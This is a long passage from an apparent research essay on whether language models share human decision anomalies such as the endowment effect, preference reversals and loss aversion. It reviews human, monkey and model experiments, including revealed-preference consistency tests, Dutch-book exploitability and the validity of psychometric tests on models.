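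Market experience may weaken the "endowment effect" by teaching people that trading is safe. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one wants from uncertainty about trading itself, such as the worry that the other person knows something. They suspected that the second mattered more. In their experiment, people they had forced to trade in earlier rounds were later much more willing to swap. If they are right, part of the effect is sensible caution about strangers who offer deals and has little to do with ownership.

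Kahneman and colleagues concluded that students' buying and selling prices for mugs showed no sign of converging with practice, even though the students learned the result of each round. This holds for most of their markets, but in one series with 74 students, the median owner's price fell from 3.8 to 1.8 times the median buyer's over five rounds. An hour of trading may be too little practice for most people, or the wrong kind, since nobody in a mug market loses anything noticeable by keeping a mug.

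Some anomalies survive much more experience than that. In *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind* (2002), List found that even professional card dealers could value a set of good cards less when he added some inferior ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that an irrelevant number still influenced the price people would accept for a good after several rounds of a market. So the card traders don't show that experience removes anomalies in general. Feedback corrects a mistake only if the person can recognize it, and a dealer who undervalues a set of cards may never learn what somebody else would have paid.

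### Monkeys with money

If people share an anomaly with animals that have never seen a market, neither markets nor language can be its only cause. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught a small colony of capuchin monkeys to exchange metal tokens for food. When prices changed, the monkeys bought more of whatever had become cheaper, much as consumer theory predicts.

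The monkeys then chose between two experimenters who sold pieces of apple. One showed a monkey one piece, and half the time added a second. The other showed two pieces, and half the time took one away. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys chose the experimenter who sometimes added a piece in about 71% of trials. In another version, both experimenters always handed over one piece, but one showed two first. The monkeys chose the other experimenter about 79% of the time. This looks like loss aversion, with the number of pieces shown as the reference point.

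In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, Silberberg and colleagues (2008) proposed a simpler explanation. Removing a piece of apple takes time, so a monkey that chose the experimenter who removed one also waited longer to eat. The researchers ran experiments with monkeys and people and concluded that a preference for faster food could explain the original results without loss aversion. The capuchin results are therefore weak evidence that loss aversion is ancient.

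If the capuchins really were loss-averse, that could be evidence for or against AI systems sharing the bias, depending on how it arose. If people and monkeys inherited loss aversion from a common ancestor, finding it in both gives no reason to expect it in a language model, which doesn't descend from that ancestor. The case for AI would be stronger if unrelated species had evolved loss aversion separately because it solved a problem they all faced. Training might then produce the same solution in an AI system that faced the same problem.

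### Limited computation

Many anomalies may arise because people try to limit mental effort. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. On this account, a person uses the method whose benefit most exceeds the time and effort it takes. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi discuss a similar goal for machines, *bounded optimality*, which an agent reaches if it does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources.

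Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested a process of this kind for preference reversals. Someone pricing a bet starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it downwards, but usually not by enough. She starts at $16 for the riskier bet and $4 for the safer one, so she prices the riskier one too high. When she chooses between the two bets, she has no such starting point.

Stopping before an estimate is accurate can be sensible, because more thought may not be worth the effort. In an invented example, a woman first prices the riskier bet at $16, though it is worth $4 to her. Each round of thought halves her error and takes effort she values at 10 cents. If each dollar of error loses her 10 cents on average, the first round saves her 60 cents, the second 30 and the third 15. A fourth would save 7.5 cents, less than the value of the effort, so she stops at $5.50, still $1.50 too high.

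If the stakes rise so that each dollar of error loses her a whole dollar, she continues for six rounds and stops at about $4.19. If people make an error because thinking takes effort, then, the error should shrink when mistakes lose them more money. Grether and Plott's incentives had little effect on the usual reversal. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their stakes were small and people who don't suspect an error have no reason to think longer.

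A language model's computation is limited in a different way from a person's. It does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each word or part of a word it produces, and it can do more by writing out intermediate steps. It can work out the expected values of the two bets in a line of arithmetic, without getting tired or bored, but it may still skip the calculation. Training that penalises long answers would act somewhat like people's reluctance to make an effort, and the model might learn to stop early on questions where this rarely hurts its score. AI systems therefore have a substitute for this human cause, and its strength depends on how developers train them and how much reasoning they pay for.

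### Evolved and emotional responses

For an animal close to starvation, losing a day's food can be fatal, while gaining an extra day's food doesn't double its chance of survival. An animal that guards what it has may therefore leave more descendants. This tendency might persist in people who have plenty of food, and they would feel it as a dislike of giving things up. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression from informal pilot studies that handing someone a mug produced a more consistent effect than giving them a right to receive one later, which fits an emotional response to possession.

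A language model doesn't get hungry, has no ancestors that starved, and can't hold a physical object, so it lacks this cause in its original form. Training could supply a substitute. Suppose a developer trains a trading program in a simulation that ends when the program has lost 20% of its money. A loss that large removes every later chance to earn reward, while an equal gain adds only a little. The program should learn to be careful with what it has, for much the same reason as the animal.

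The training would only make the program cautious about what can end the simulation, which can be fully consistent with maximising expected utility. To be loss-averse in the way prospect theory describes, the program would have to treat the same final outcome differently depending on whether someone described it as a gain or a loss. It might do so if it had learned a shortcut, such as "avoid whatever is labelled a loss", that worked in training but doesn't always work elsewhere. Someone who predicts loss aversion in an AI system on evolutionary grounds has to point to training that would have rewarded loss aversion.

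### Learned social meaning

People also use prices to communicate. They learn that sellers should ask for more than they would accept, and buyers should offer less than they would pay. Kahneman and colleagues note that people might do this from habit even when it gains them nothing. But the same students set accurate prices for tokens under the same rules, which is evidence against habit as the main cause of the mug result. Still, a mug may have a meaning that a token doesn't, because selling back a mug that somebody gave you a few minutes ago may seem rude.

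Language models are likely to learn such meanings easily, since people express them in words. A model's training data contains many more negotiations than any person has taken part in, and developers add further norms when they train it as an assistant. If one of these anomalies results from a social norm, an assistant could share much of its cause. But it may lack a person's reasons for following the norm. A person who asks a high price hopes to make money, and someone who keeps a gift avoids offending the giver. An assistant in a one-off experiment has neither reason, unless its training has taught it to act as though it did.

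We can test whether an agent is using a norm or merely repeating it by putting the agent in a situation where the norm serves no purpose. For example, an agent that asks a high price to leave room for bargaining should lower it when told that a random draw will set the price and that bargaining is impossible. Most students in the random-price experiment did not lower theirs, so bargaining strategy is unlikely to explain their behaviour. We could run the same test on a shopping agent.

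### Artefacts of the question

Some anomalies may come from the way experimenters ask questions. In preference reversal experiments, a participant usually chooses between two bets and also states a selling price for each. The experimenter draws a random offer, and the participant sells if the offer is at least as high as her price. Collins and James (2015) try to explain preference reversals by combining the differences between these two ways of answering with randomness in people's choices.

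Randomness alone is not enough. Suppose half the participants truly prefer each bet, and they make a mistake in 10% of their choices and 30% of their price comparisons. The share who choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 17%.

By symmetry, the rate of the opposite reversal is also 17%. In Grether and Plott's flat-pay group, whose choices split almost evenly between the bets, the two rates were 27% and less than 6%. Something must push prices in one direction, such as people setting a price by starting from the amount they could win.

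Changing how people think about the bets can also weaken the effect. In *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, Wedell and Bockenholt (1990) described each bet as being played once, 10 times or 100 times. Reversals were common for a single play but less so for repeated play. Over 100 plays, the bets in the pair above would win about $386 and $385 on average, so a single $16 prize is no longer an obvious starting point for valuing the bet.

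This cause can apply fully to a language model, because the model receives the same question. The model may also produce artefacts of its own, for example if it tends to pick whichever option comes first. When choices are evenly split, randomness in its word choice should by itself produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other. A researcher who counts only reversals in the usual direction could therefore mistake noise for a human bias.

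### Copying the result without the cause

Models could also pick up human anomalies from what people have written. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish systems that take in human biases through data from systems whose irrationality comes from the rules their designers gave them. Language models mostly belong to the first group. Even without any reluctance of its own to part with things, a base model that continues a story about a woman selling her mug may give her a high asking price, because people in such stories ask high prices.

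A model's training text probably also includes the experiments. Ruggeri and colleagues describe the 1979 paper on prospect theory as the most cited in economics, and its questions appear in textbooks, lecture notes and blog posts. A model asked to choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000 may have seen both the typical answer and an explanation of why it is a mistake, so it could give the typical answer or the corrected one. Whether its answer looks human or rational, the model may be reciting it, in which case the answer would not show how the model handles a new risk.

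Researchers have already measured several of these anomalies in language models, but a match with human results doesn't by itself show whether a model is imitating people or shares the cause of their behavior. An anomaly caused by the effort of thinking or by penalties for losses depends on the situation, including how hard the problem is and what the agent stands to lose, while an imitated anomaly depends on how closely the question's text resembles the model's training text.

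Real stakes matter to a person because she can spend the money. If a model is only copying how people write, a real payment should make no difference to its answers as long as the wording stays the same. The sum mentioned could make a difference, though, because people write differently about a $5 mug and a $500,000 house. A researcher who wants to test the effect of stakes should therefore keep the wording fixed and vary what the agent actually gains or loses, through its training reward or its working budget.

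Practice also works differently for models. A person who has lost money three times remembers the losses. A model can use earlier rounds only if a record of them is in its context or it has been retrained on them. Even then, it might become consistent because it is copying stories in which exploited people usually learn to be consistent. To test this, a trader could always buy from the agent at its higher price and sell to it at its lower one, so that every preference reversal earns the agent a profit. An agent that learns from results should keep reversing its preferences, while one that copies the familiar story should reverse them less.

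The response to rewording may be the easiest difference to test. An experimenter can replace the mug and the dollars with an invented object and an invented currency, but leave the numbers and the ownership unchanged. A human-like cause should still operate, while imitation should weaken as the text becomes less familiar. The experimenter can also keep the mug but remove the reason for the effect, by telling the agent that it can exchange its mug for exactly $3 at the end and can't use it for anything else. The mug is then a token, and people traded tokens at their cash value. An agent that still asks for $6 is probably responding to the word "mug".

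The better a model imitates people, the less decisive these tests are. To predict what people will do in situations nobody has written about, a model might have to learn something like a reference point and compare outcomes with it. Its behaviour would then stay the same when the vocabulary changed, even though it learned the pattern from text. The model would have a working version of the human mechanism, but not for the reason humans have it. A developer could still change the behaviour by training the model on different text, which would be easier than changing a person's fear of hunger.

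### Predictions for an AI system

Suppose an AI agent with a budget shows one of these anomalies. For each cause, the table lists what we would expect to see if that cause were the main one.

| Main cause | Larger real stakes | Practice with feedback | New wording, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited computation | Anomaly shrinks if the agent reasons longer when mistakes cost more | Shrinks if the agent finds a better method | Stays, unless the new wording makes the problem easier |
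| Training that punished losses | Stays or grows | Stays until retraining, or until the agent learns that this loss is harmless | Stays wherever the agent recognises a loss |
| Learned social meaning | Shrinks if following the norm costs the agent something it acts to get | Shrinks as the agent learns that the norm doesn't apply | Shrinks when nobody is called a buyer, a seller or a giver |
| Artefact of the question | Mostly stays | Stays while the format stays | Stays, but disappears when the format changes |
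| Imitation of human text | No effect if the words are the same | Follows whatever usually happens in similar texts | Weakens as the text becomes less familiar |

A single test will rarely identify the cause, because several causes can produce the same result. For example, an agent that overprices risky bets even when the stakes are raised may be copying people or responding to the way the question asks for a price. The experimenter could then have it choose between the bet and a series of fixed sums instead of naming a price. The overpricing should disappear if it came from naming prices, but it should remain if the agent is imitating people and people in similar texts also turn down the fixed sums. If it remains, the experimenter could rewrite the bets with invented prizes. If the agent still overprices them, and stops only when given more room to reason, the most likely cause is limited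 computation, and other agents with equally little room should overprice the same bets.

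## What do direct tests of language models show?

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that economists and psychologists designed for people. Some check whether a model's choices are consistent, and others whether it makes the same mistakes as people. The results often depend on details of wording that should not matter, so we also need to know what the tests measure in a model.

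### Choosing from a budget

Economists can check whether someone's purchases fit a utility function without knowing the function. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she likes the first at least as much. According to the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, if a chain of purchases reveals that she likes basket A at least as much as basket B, she must never buy B when A would have cost less. Andrews proposes testing AI systems with Afriat's theorem, which states that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function would lead a shopper to make all of them.

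The shopper in the earlier bread and cheese example violates the axiom. Each time, she spent $10 on one basket when she could have bought the other for $8, so her purchases imply that she prefers each basket to the other.

The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the violation is. To calculate it, we count a comparison only if the other basket would have cost at most some fraction *e* of what she spent. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is $9, so the $8 baskets still count and the contradiction remains. If *e* is 0.8, the limit is $8 and neither basket costs less than that, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and the contradiction disappears. The index is the largest *e* that leaves no contradiction, which is 0.8 here. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

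*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods. It did 25 tasks in each of four areas: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The experimenters ran the whole series 100 times and also gave the same tasks to people.

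They also tried two other formats. In one, they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point. In the other, they offered eleven combinations from the same budget instead of letting the model name its own amounts. The table shows the average index.

| Area | People, standard format | GPT-3.5, standard format | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
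| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. The test is hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random violated the axiom. But a program can earn a perfect score of 1 by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its points on each good or always buying equal amounts, because each rule maximises some utility function. GPT-3.5 shifted its spending towards the cheaper good, so it wasn't just splitting its points in half, but the index can't show how it arrived at its choices.

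Rewording the prices did not change the budgets, so a model with stable preferences should have chosen as before, but the tested model's scores fell in all four areas. When sharing money, it tended to give more to whichever person had become more expensive to give to. People also became less consistent in the new formats, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when a task is unfamiliar, the model may rely on phrases common in its training text, such as "equal split".

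Imitation could therefore explain GPT-3.5's consistency as well as its mistakes. If the model had learned sensible answers to budget problems in their usual format, it would do well in that format and worse in others. Imitation should therefore concern people who predict that AI will be coherent as much as those who predict that it will have human biases.

Using only two goods also limits what the scores mean. With two goods, every violation of the axiom includes two purchases that directly contradict each other, so the test can't detect an agent like Gustafsson's academic, whose preferences form a circle only when there are three options. Andrews expects the axiom to be harder to satisfy in richer settings. Testing those would take many more questions than people are willing to answer, but such tests are easy to run on a model.

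### Reasoning before answering

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) wrote questions to measure how often models' decisions satisfied the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families, models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Models that answered without doing so often failed even basic requirements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar contrast in earlier work, where models' choices were almost completely rational with step-by-step reasoning, but without it were noisy and sometimes ignored probabilities.

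We would expect this result if limited computation caused many of the inconsistencies. But written reasoning might also help by leading the model to a method it has seen in textbooks. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between a certain sum *S* and a probability *p* of winning a larger sum *G*. With reasoning turned on, it switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where

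*pG* − *S* = 0.

By this rule it would take a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a certain $5.

The axioms don't require anyone to choose this way. A coherent agent may prefer the certain $5 because it values a second $50 less than the first. Qwen3's choices were therefore more specific than coherence requires. The model seems to have calculated expected winnings, which is a good method for a textbook problem about small sums. We would need other tests to find out whether it is equally consistent when there is nothing to calculate, such as when it chooses between jobs or holidays.

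A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to its choice. In one example from Tak and colleagues, a model choosing between receiving $20 and receiving $30 reasoned at length about whether an AI can receive money. It concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30. The larger Qwen3-8B, offered $105 tomorrow or $100 today, went back and forth about interest rates and answered "Indifferent". Such an answer could reflect true indifference, a preferential gap, or confusion about the question, which have different consequences for the coherence theorems.

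Some tests also use the theorems' terms with different meanings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a "completeness index" measures the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. If the options are A and B, a model that always answers A or B scores 1. But an agent with preferential gaps could do that too, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model's preferences are complete in the sense the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

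### Bets that a model is certain to lose

If a model's answers are inconsistent, an opponent may be able to exploit them. Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) built Dutch books against language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps against their intransitive preferences. This shows that exploiting a model is possible in principle, but the size of the loss also matters.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest guaranteed loss for 15 models. They showed each model a share's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a ticket on each of the separate events, and sold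 a third of a ticket on the combined event, would make

(0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

whatever the share did.

For tickets that pay $1, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per ticket against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, as in earlier studies of forecasts.

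The same model could be much more or less exploitable depending on its prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar added a summary of how often each outcome had occurred, but less coherent when they told it how to turn those frequencies into a forecast. A news headline about the company also made it less coherent. A headline might reasonably change a forecast, but it shouldn't make the probabilities contradict one another. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit from exploiting a model tenfold.

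Andrews and Sarkar put each question to the model in a separate session, so it could not check its answers against earlier ones. This is realistic for a chatbot with many users, but less so for an agent that keeps a record of its bets. The bets were also hypothetical. The results therefore show how consistent a model's answers are with one another, but are only indirect evidence of how an agent with an account would trade.

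An agent that gives the same event different probabilities under different descriptions is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, if it is willing to bet on those probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a check for this framing effect. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to "the team wins" and 0.5 to "the team doesn't fail to win". A bookmaker can sell it a ticket under the first description for 60 cents, buy one from it under the second for 50 cents, and keep 10 cents whether or not the team wins.

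### Which human anomalies do models show?

In a 2025 paper cited by Tak and colleagues, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making. A model can learn a bias entirely from people and still show it more strongly than they do. Suppose 70% of people give the biased answer to a question, and a model trained on their answers always gives the most common one. The model will then give the biased answer 100% of the time.

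In tests of economic choice, some anomalies seen in people were missing and others were reversed. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B a series of coin tosses that would each win it an amount *G* or lose it an amount *L*. A person who gives losses twice as much weight as gains will accept only if *G* is at least 2*L*, so they will risk losing $100 only if they could win at least $200. Qwen3 showed little of this loss aversion, and almost none of the usual tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

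It did strongly prefer a gamble with known 50/50 odds to one with unknown odds, an anomaly called *ambiguity aversion* that is common in people. It also showed the reverse of the endowment effect, naming lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern, and the pattern persisted overall when the researchers framed the task differently.

The reversed effect is more dangerous for an agent than the human one. A person who won't sell a mug for less than $7 or buy one for more than $3 misses some good trades, but nobody can make money by trading the mug back and forth with him. An agent that will buy at $7 and sell at $3 loses $4 each time a trader sells it a mug and buys it back. The finding about people would have led us to expect the opposite mistake.

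Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them norms of fair pricing that discourage asking for more. If so, the result comes from a learned social meaning, but one that the models learned from training as assistants rather than from bargaining, as people do. Simple imitation of human sellers does not easily explain the result either, because human sellers usually ask for more than buyers offer.

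The experiments with emotion are more informative about causes. Fear tends to reduce risk-taking in people, and Tak and colleagues tried to produce this effect in models in two ways. When they told Qwen3 to act as though it were mildly afraid, it never gambled, however good the odds. Its written reasoning was calm in tone and treated fear as part of the instructions. When they added a pattern associated with fear directly to the model's internal activity, it became more cautious but still responded to the size of the prize, as frightened people do.

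A model can choose the cautious option because it has worked out what a frightened person would do, or because the way it weighs the options has changed. Both methods reduced gambling, so that result alone can't distinguish the two causes. The second method comes closer to testing for a shared mechanism, but its effects were smaller and less reliable, and a pattern that researchers have labelled "fear" may not work like fear in a person.

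*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar problem for prospect theory. In a simulated casino, GPT-4.1 took very different risks when it played a rich person and a poor one, with average risk scores 4.15 standard deviations apart. The differences fit prospect theory, but the model might instead have been acting out stereotypes of rich and poor people. The paper suggests that if both explanations predict the same behaviour, choosing between them may be only a matter of framing. That may be true within the casino, but the explanations could predict different behaviour elsewhere. If the model is comparing outcomes with a reference point, we should be able to change its choices by moving that point without mentioning wealth or poverty.

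### Who is taking the test?

These results also show that whether choices look consistent depends on which prompt we treat as the agent. If we combined the choices of the rich gambler and the poor one, we would find many contradictions, even though each character might be perfectly consistent.

Testing a model within one role, as Andrews recommends, avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee consistency. He reports that Wen (2025) gave models professional personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, and found that this substantially reduced their compliance with the axiom of revealed preference. By contrast, GPT-3.5 was about equally consistent when Chen and colleagues changed the age, sex, education or ethnicity of its persona. The study's standard instructions already told it to act as a human decision maker, so even its high scores were measured while it played a role. We don't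 know whether it would choose the same way if it were spending a company's money and hadn't been told to act as a person.

The way a study creates its simulated respondents can affect its results. In *AI Psychometrics*, language models answered a survey much as human shoppers do, but each model's answers varied too little for statistical analysis. The researchers therefore created each respondent by filling in one answer at random and having the model answer the remaining questions one by one, with all the earlier answers in view. If a model tended to follow a high rating with more high ratings, usefulness and intention to buy would appear related. The relation the study found may therefore come partly from this procedure rather than from anything the model had learned about shopping.

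### Do the tests measure the same thing in a model?

*From Prompts to Constructs* combines two approaches to judging such research: psychometrics, which examines what a score means, and causal inference, which examines what can be concluded from an experiment. Experiments on language models often need both because the same answer is a measurement of the model and the outcome of the experiment. The framework draws on one account in which a measure is valid only if the system has the attribute being measured and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score. By that standard, a valid test of loss aversion would require that something in the model gives losses extra weight and that altering it changes the score.

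The framework requires more evidence for more ambitious claims. To report how a model answers a questionnaire under certain conditions, we need to show that the answers are reliable. To claim that the model simulates people, we must also show that its answers still match theirs when we change the format without changing the meaning. To claim that the model helps explain human thought, we need evidence that its internal processes resemble ours in the relevant way.

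Many published results would probably not meet even the first of these standards. In one set of moral dilemmas, the models seemed to prefer saving more lives, and saving humans over animals. When Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. If changing the labels changes the preference, the test is at least partly measuring a response to labels. Some models have also agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

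Models can also make the opposite mistake of giving the same answer after the meaning has changed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier studies and changed a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). On the original descriptions, the average ratings of people and models were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97 or higher.

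Rewording the descriptions changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points across all 30 items, but changed GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and cutting it off "to shave him" at +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o-mini rated both at about +3.8.

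Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that odd wording was not a mistake, which makes it less likely that the model took the strange sentences for typing errors. They also tested Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its ratings changed by 1.25 points on average, hardly more than the 1.18 points for the model it was built from. At least for these items, training on human responses had not made the model follow changes in meaning much more closely.

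Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology, but their results better support the narrower claim that the four models they tested matched people on familiar moral descriptions without responding to changes in meaning as people do. None of the four was a reasoning model of the kind that Tak and colleagues found most consistent. Still, the results show that a model can reach a correlation of 0.97 on a standard test without using a process that works like a person's.

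Memorised test items are one likely reason. *From Prompts to Constructs* notes that questions from standard personality tests appear word for word in web text, but it is hard to measure how much this matters. In one check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised a published experiment in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce its central statistic. A researcher would have thought the results badly contaminated after testing only for recognition, but would have found no problem after testing only for recall.

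### What does a match with human results establish?

Researchers often try to validate a model by counting how many human experiments it reproduces. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such comparison, in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 studies with language models. At best, 81% of the main effects had the same direction and statistical significance as in people. But up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulation, depending on the model. If one model had both rates, a significant effect in it would be very weak evidence that people show the same effect.

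A model can also match a human effect without responding to the treatment at all. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) examined GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, which tested 156 hypotheses about how a message or other treatment would affect people. They counted a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect, and applied the same rule to a "zero reference" that always predicts no effect.

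The zero reference passes whenever

|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < *δ*,

where *b* is the effect in people, *SE* is the standard error of that estimate and *δ* is the permitted difference. Since all of these numbers come from the human experiment and the chosen standard, we can work out whether the zero reference will pass before running a model. For example, one experiment told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. This barely changed how willing people were to speak up about the subject. The effect was 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028, so

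0.007 + 1.645 × 0.028 ≈ 0.053.

At the standard of 0.10 that Shao and colleagues set for this experiment, a model that ignores the message completely counts as matching people.

GPT-4 matched people on 58 of the 156 hypotheses, but the zero reference also passed on 42 of those 58. The zero reference passed on 72 hypotheses in total, so it did better than GPT-4 by this measure. The 58 matches alone therefore give no reason to think that GPT-4 had learned anything about how people respond.

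The hypotheses where the zero reference failed provided better evidence. GPT-4 matched people on 16 of them, whereas Shao and colleagues calculated that a model with no real response would match about 1.6 by chance. GPT-4's predicted effects also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.81. GPT-4 therefore predicted something about people's responses, but the number of matches was a poor way to show it.

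Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in the global warming experiment, using each person's earlier answers. Its average change in willingness to speak up was close enough to the human average to count as a match. The message was supposed to work by changing people's beliefs about what other Americans think, but those beliefs rose by only 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation, compared with 0.351 in people.

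Participants who had underestimated support for climate action the most changed their beliefs the most, and the participants simulated by Sonnet 5.5 followed nearly the same pattern. But the simulated participants' beliefs changed only about a fifth as much on average. This difference did not show in the results for willingness to speak up, where the model matched people, because in this experiment even a large change in beliefs had almost no effect on people's willingness.

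When a model's answers match a human anomaly, the match is evidence that the model shares the human cause only if a match would be less likely without that cause. Suppose we give a probability of one third to each of three explanations of the model's answers: the model shares the human cause, it imitates familiar text, or it doesn't respond to the treatment. On a standard test where people show only a small effect, the chance of a match might be 90% under each of the first two explanations and 80% under the third. A match then barely changes the probabilities of the three explanations, which become about 35%, 35% and 31%.

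Now suppose we test a large effect and describe the problem in unfamiliar words. The chance of a match might be 80% with a shared cause, 20% with imitation and 5% with no response. If each explanation again starts at a probability of one third, a match raises the probability of a shared cause to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.05), or about 76%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two tests does not depend on their exact values. GPT-4o-mini failed a test of the second kind when it kept its moral ratings after the meaning had changed. This failure is stronger evidence against a shared cause than the model's near-perfect correlation on the original wording is evidence for it.

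## Do results on present models hold for more capable ones?

GPT-4o-mini gave the same moral ratings when the meaning of the descriptions changed. If we conclude from this that a model released in 2028 will do the same, we are importing a finding from a source (GPT-4o-mini) to a target (the later model), as we would be if the source were a group of students in an experiment with mugs.

Generalizing from present language models to more capable ones is in one way easier than generalizing from people, because two language models probably have more in common with each other than with a person. Trott notes that assuming a shared mechanism can be a useful rule of thumb in biology when evolution has conserved the mechanism, but that it helps less in predicting the response to a new drug. Successive language models also share a good deal, such as their early training on predicting text, but the assumption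 may help less when a model is trained with a new method.

The inference is harder in another way, because this is where the extrapolator's circle is hardest to escape. Toxicologists couldn't give people aflatoxin but could study human cells, whereas nobody can study part of a model that doesn't exist yet. The nearest substitutes are a smaller model trained in the same way or an unfinished version of the model, and neither is available until a developer has decided how to build the new model.

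Researchers look for trends by giving the same test to a series of models and checking whether the result changes steadily with size or capability. Extrapolating the trend to future models assumes that whatever produced it will continue to operate.

### Human-like errors that grew and then vanished

A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but many people say 40. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 new puzzles that invite similar mistakes to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and gave several hundred people a selection each.

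People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time. The smallest models did so less than 5% of the time, mostly because they didn't understand the question. The share rose to 21% for a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to 70–90% for the largest versions. It then fell to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and to zero for GPT-4, which solved 96% of the puzzles.

Anyone extrapolating from the GPT-3 models would have expected larger models to make at least as many of these errors. Greater size probably didn't cause the drop. The GPT-3 model davinci-003 fell for 80% of the traps, and OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training that model for conversation, so the two are probably about the same size.

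Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about the cause of the improvement, because OpenAI had disclosed little about the training. It may have been the way human trainers rated and demonstrated answers, or training on similar puzzles. When the experimenters showed davinci-003 two solved examples of one type of puzzle, its accuracy on that type rose from 2% to 92%, although it could solve these puzzles by repeating a number from the question. Training on similar puzzles is less likely to explain the improvement on questions with a false assumption, such as who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (it is in Barcelona), because these questions have little in common. Davinci-003 identified the false assumption in 18% of them and GPT-4 in 88%.

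The prediction that models trained on human writing would make human mistakes held for the large GPT-3 models but not for the models that replaced them.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented each pair in both orders, asked repeatedly, and fitted a formula in which the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

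P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability.

The formula predicted choices better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model tossed a coin for each pair. More capable models also assigned lotteries values closer to their expected utility.

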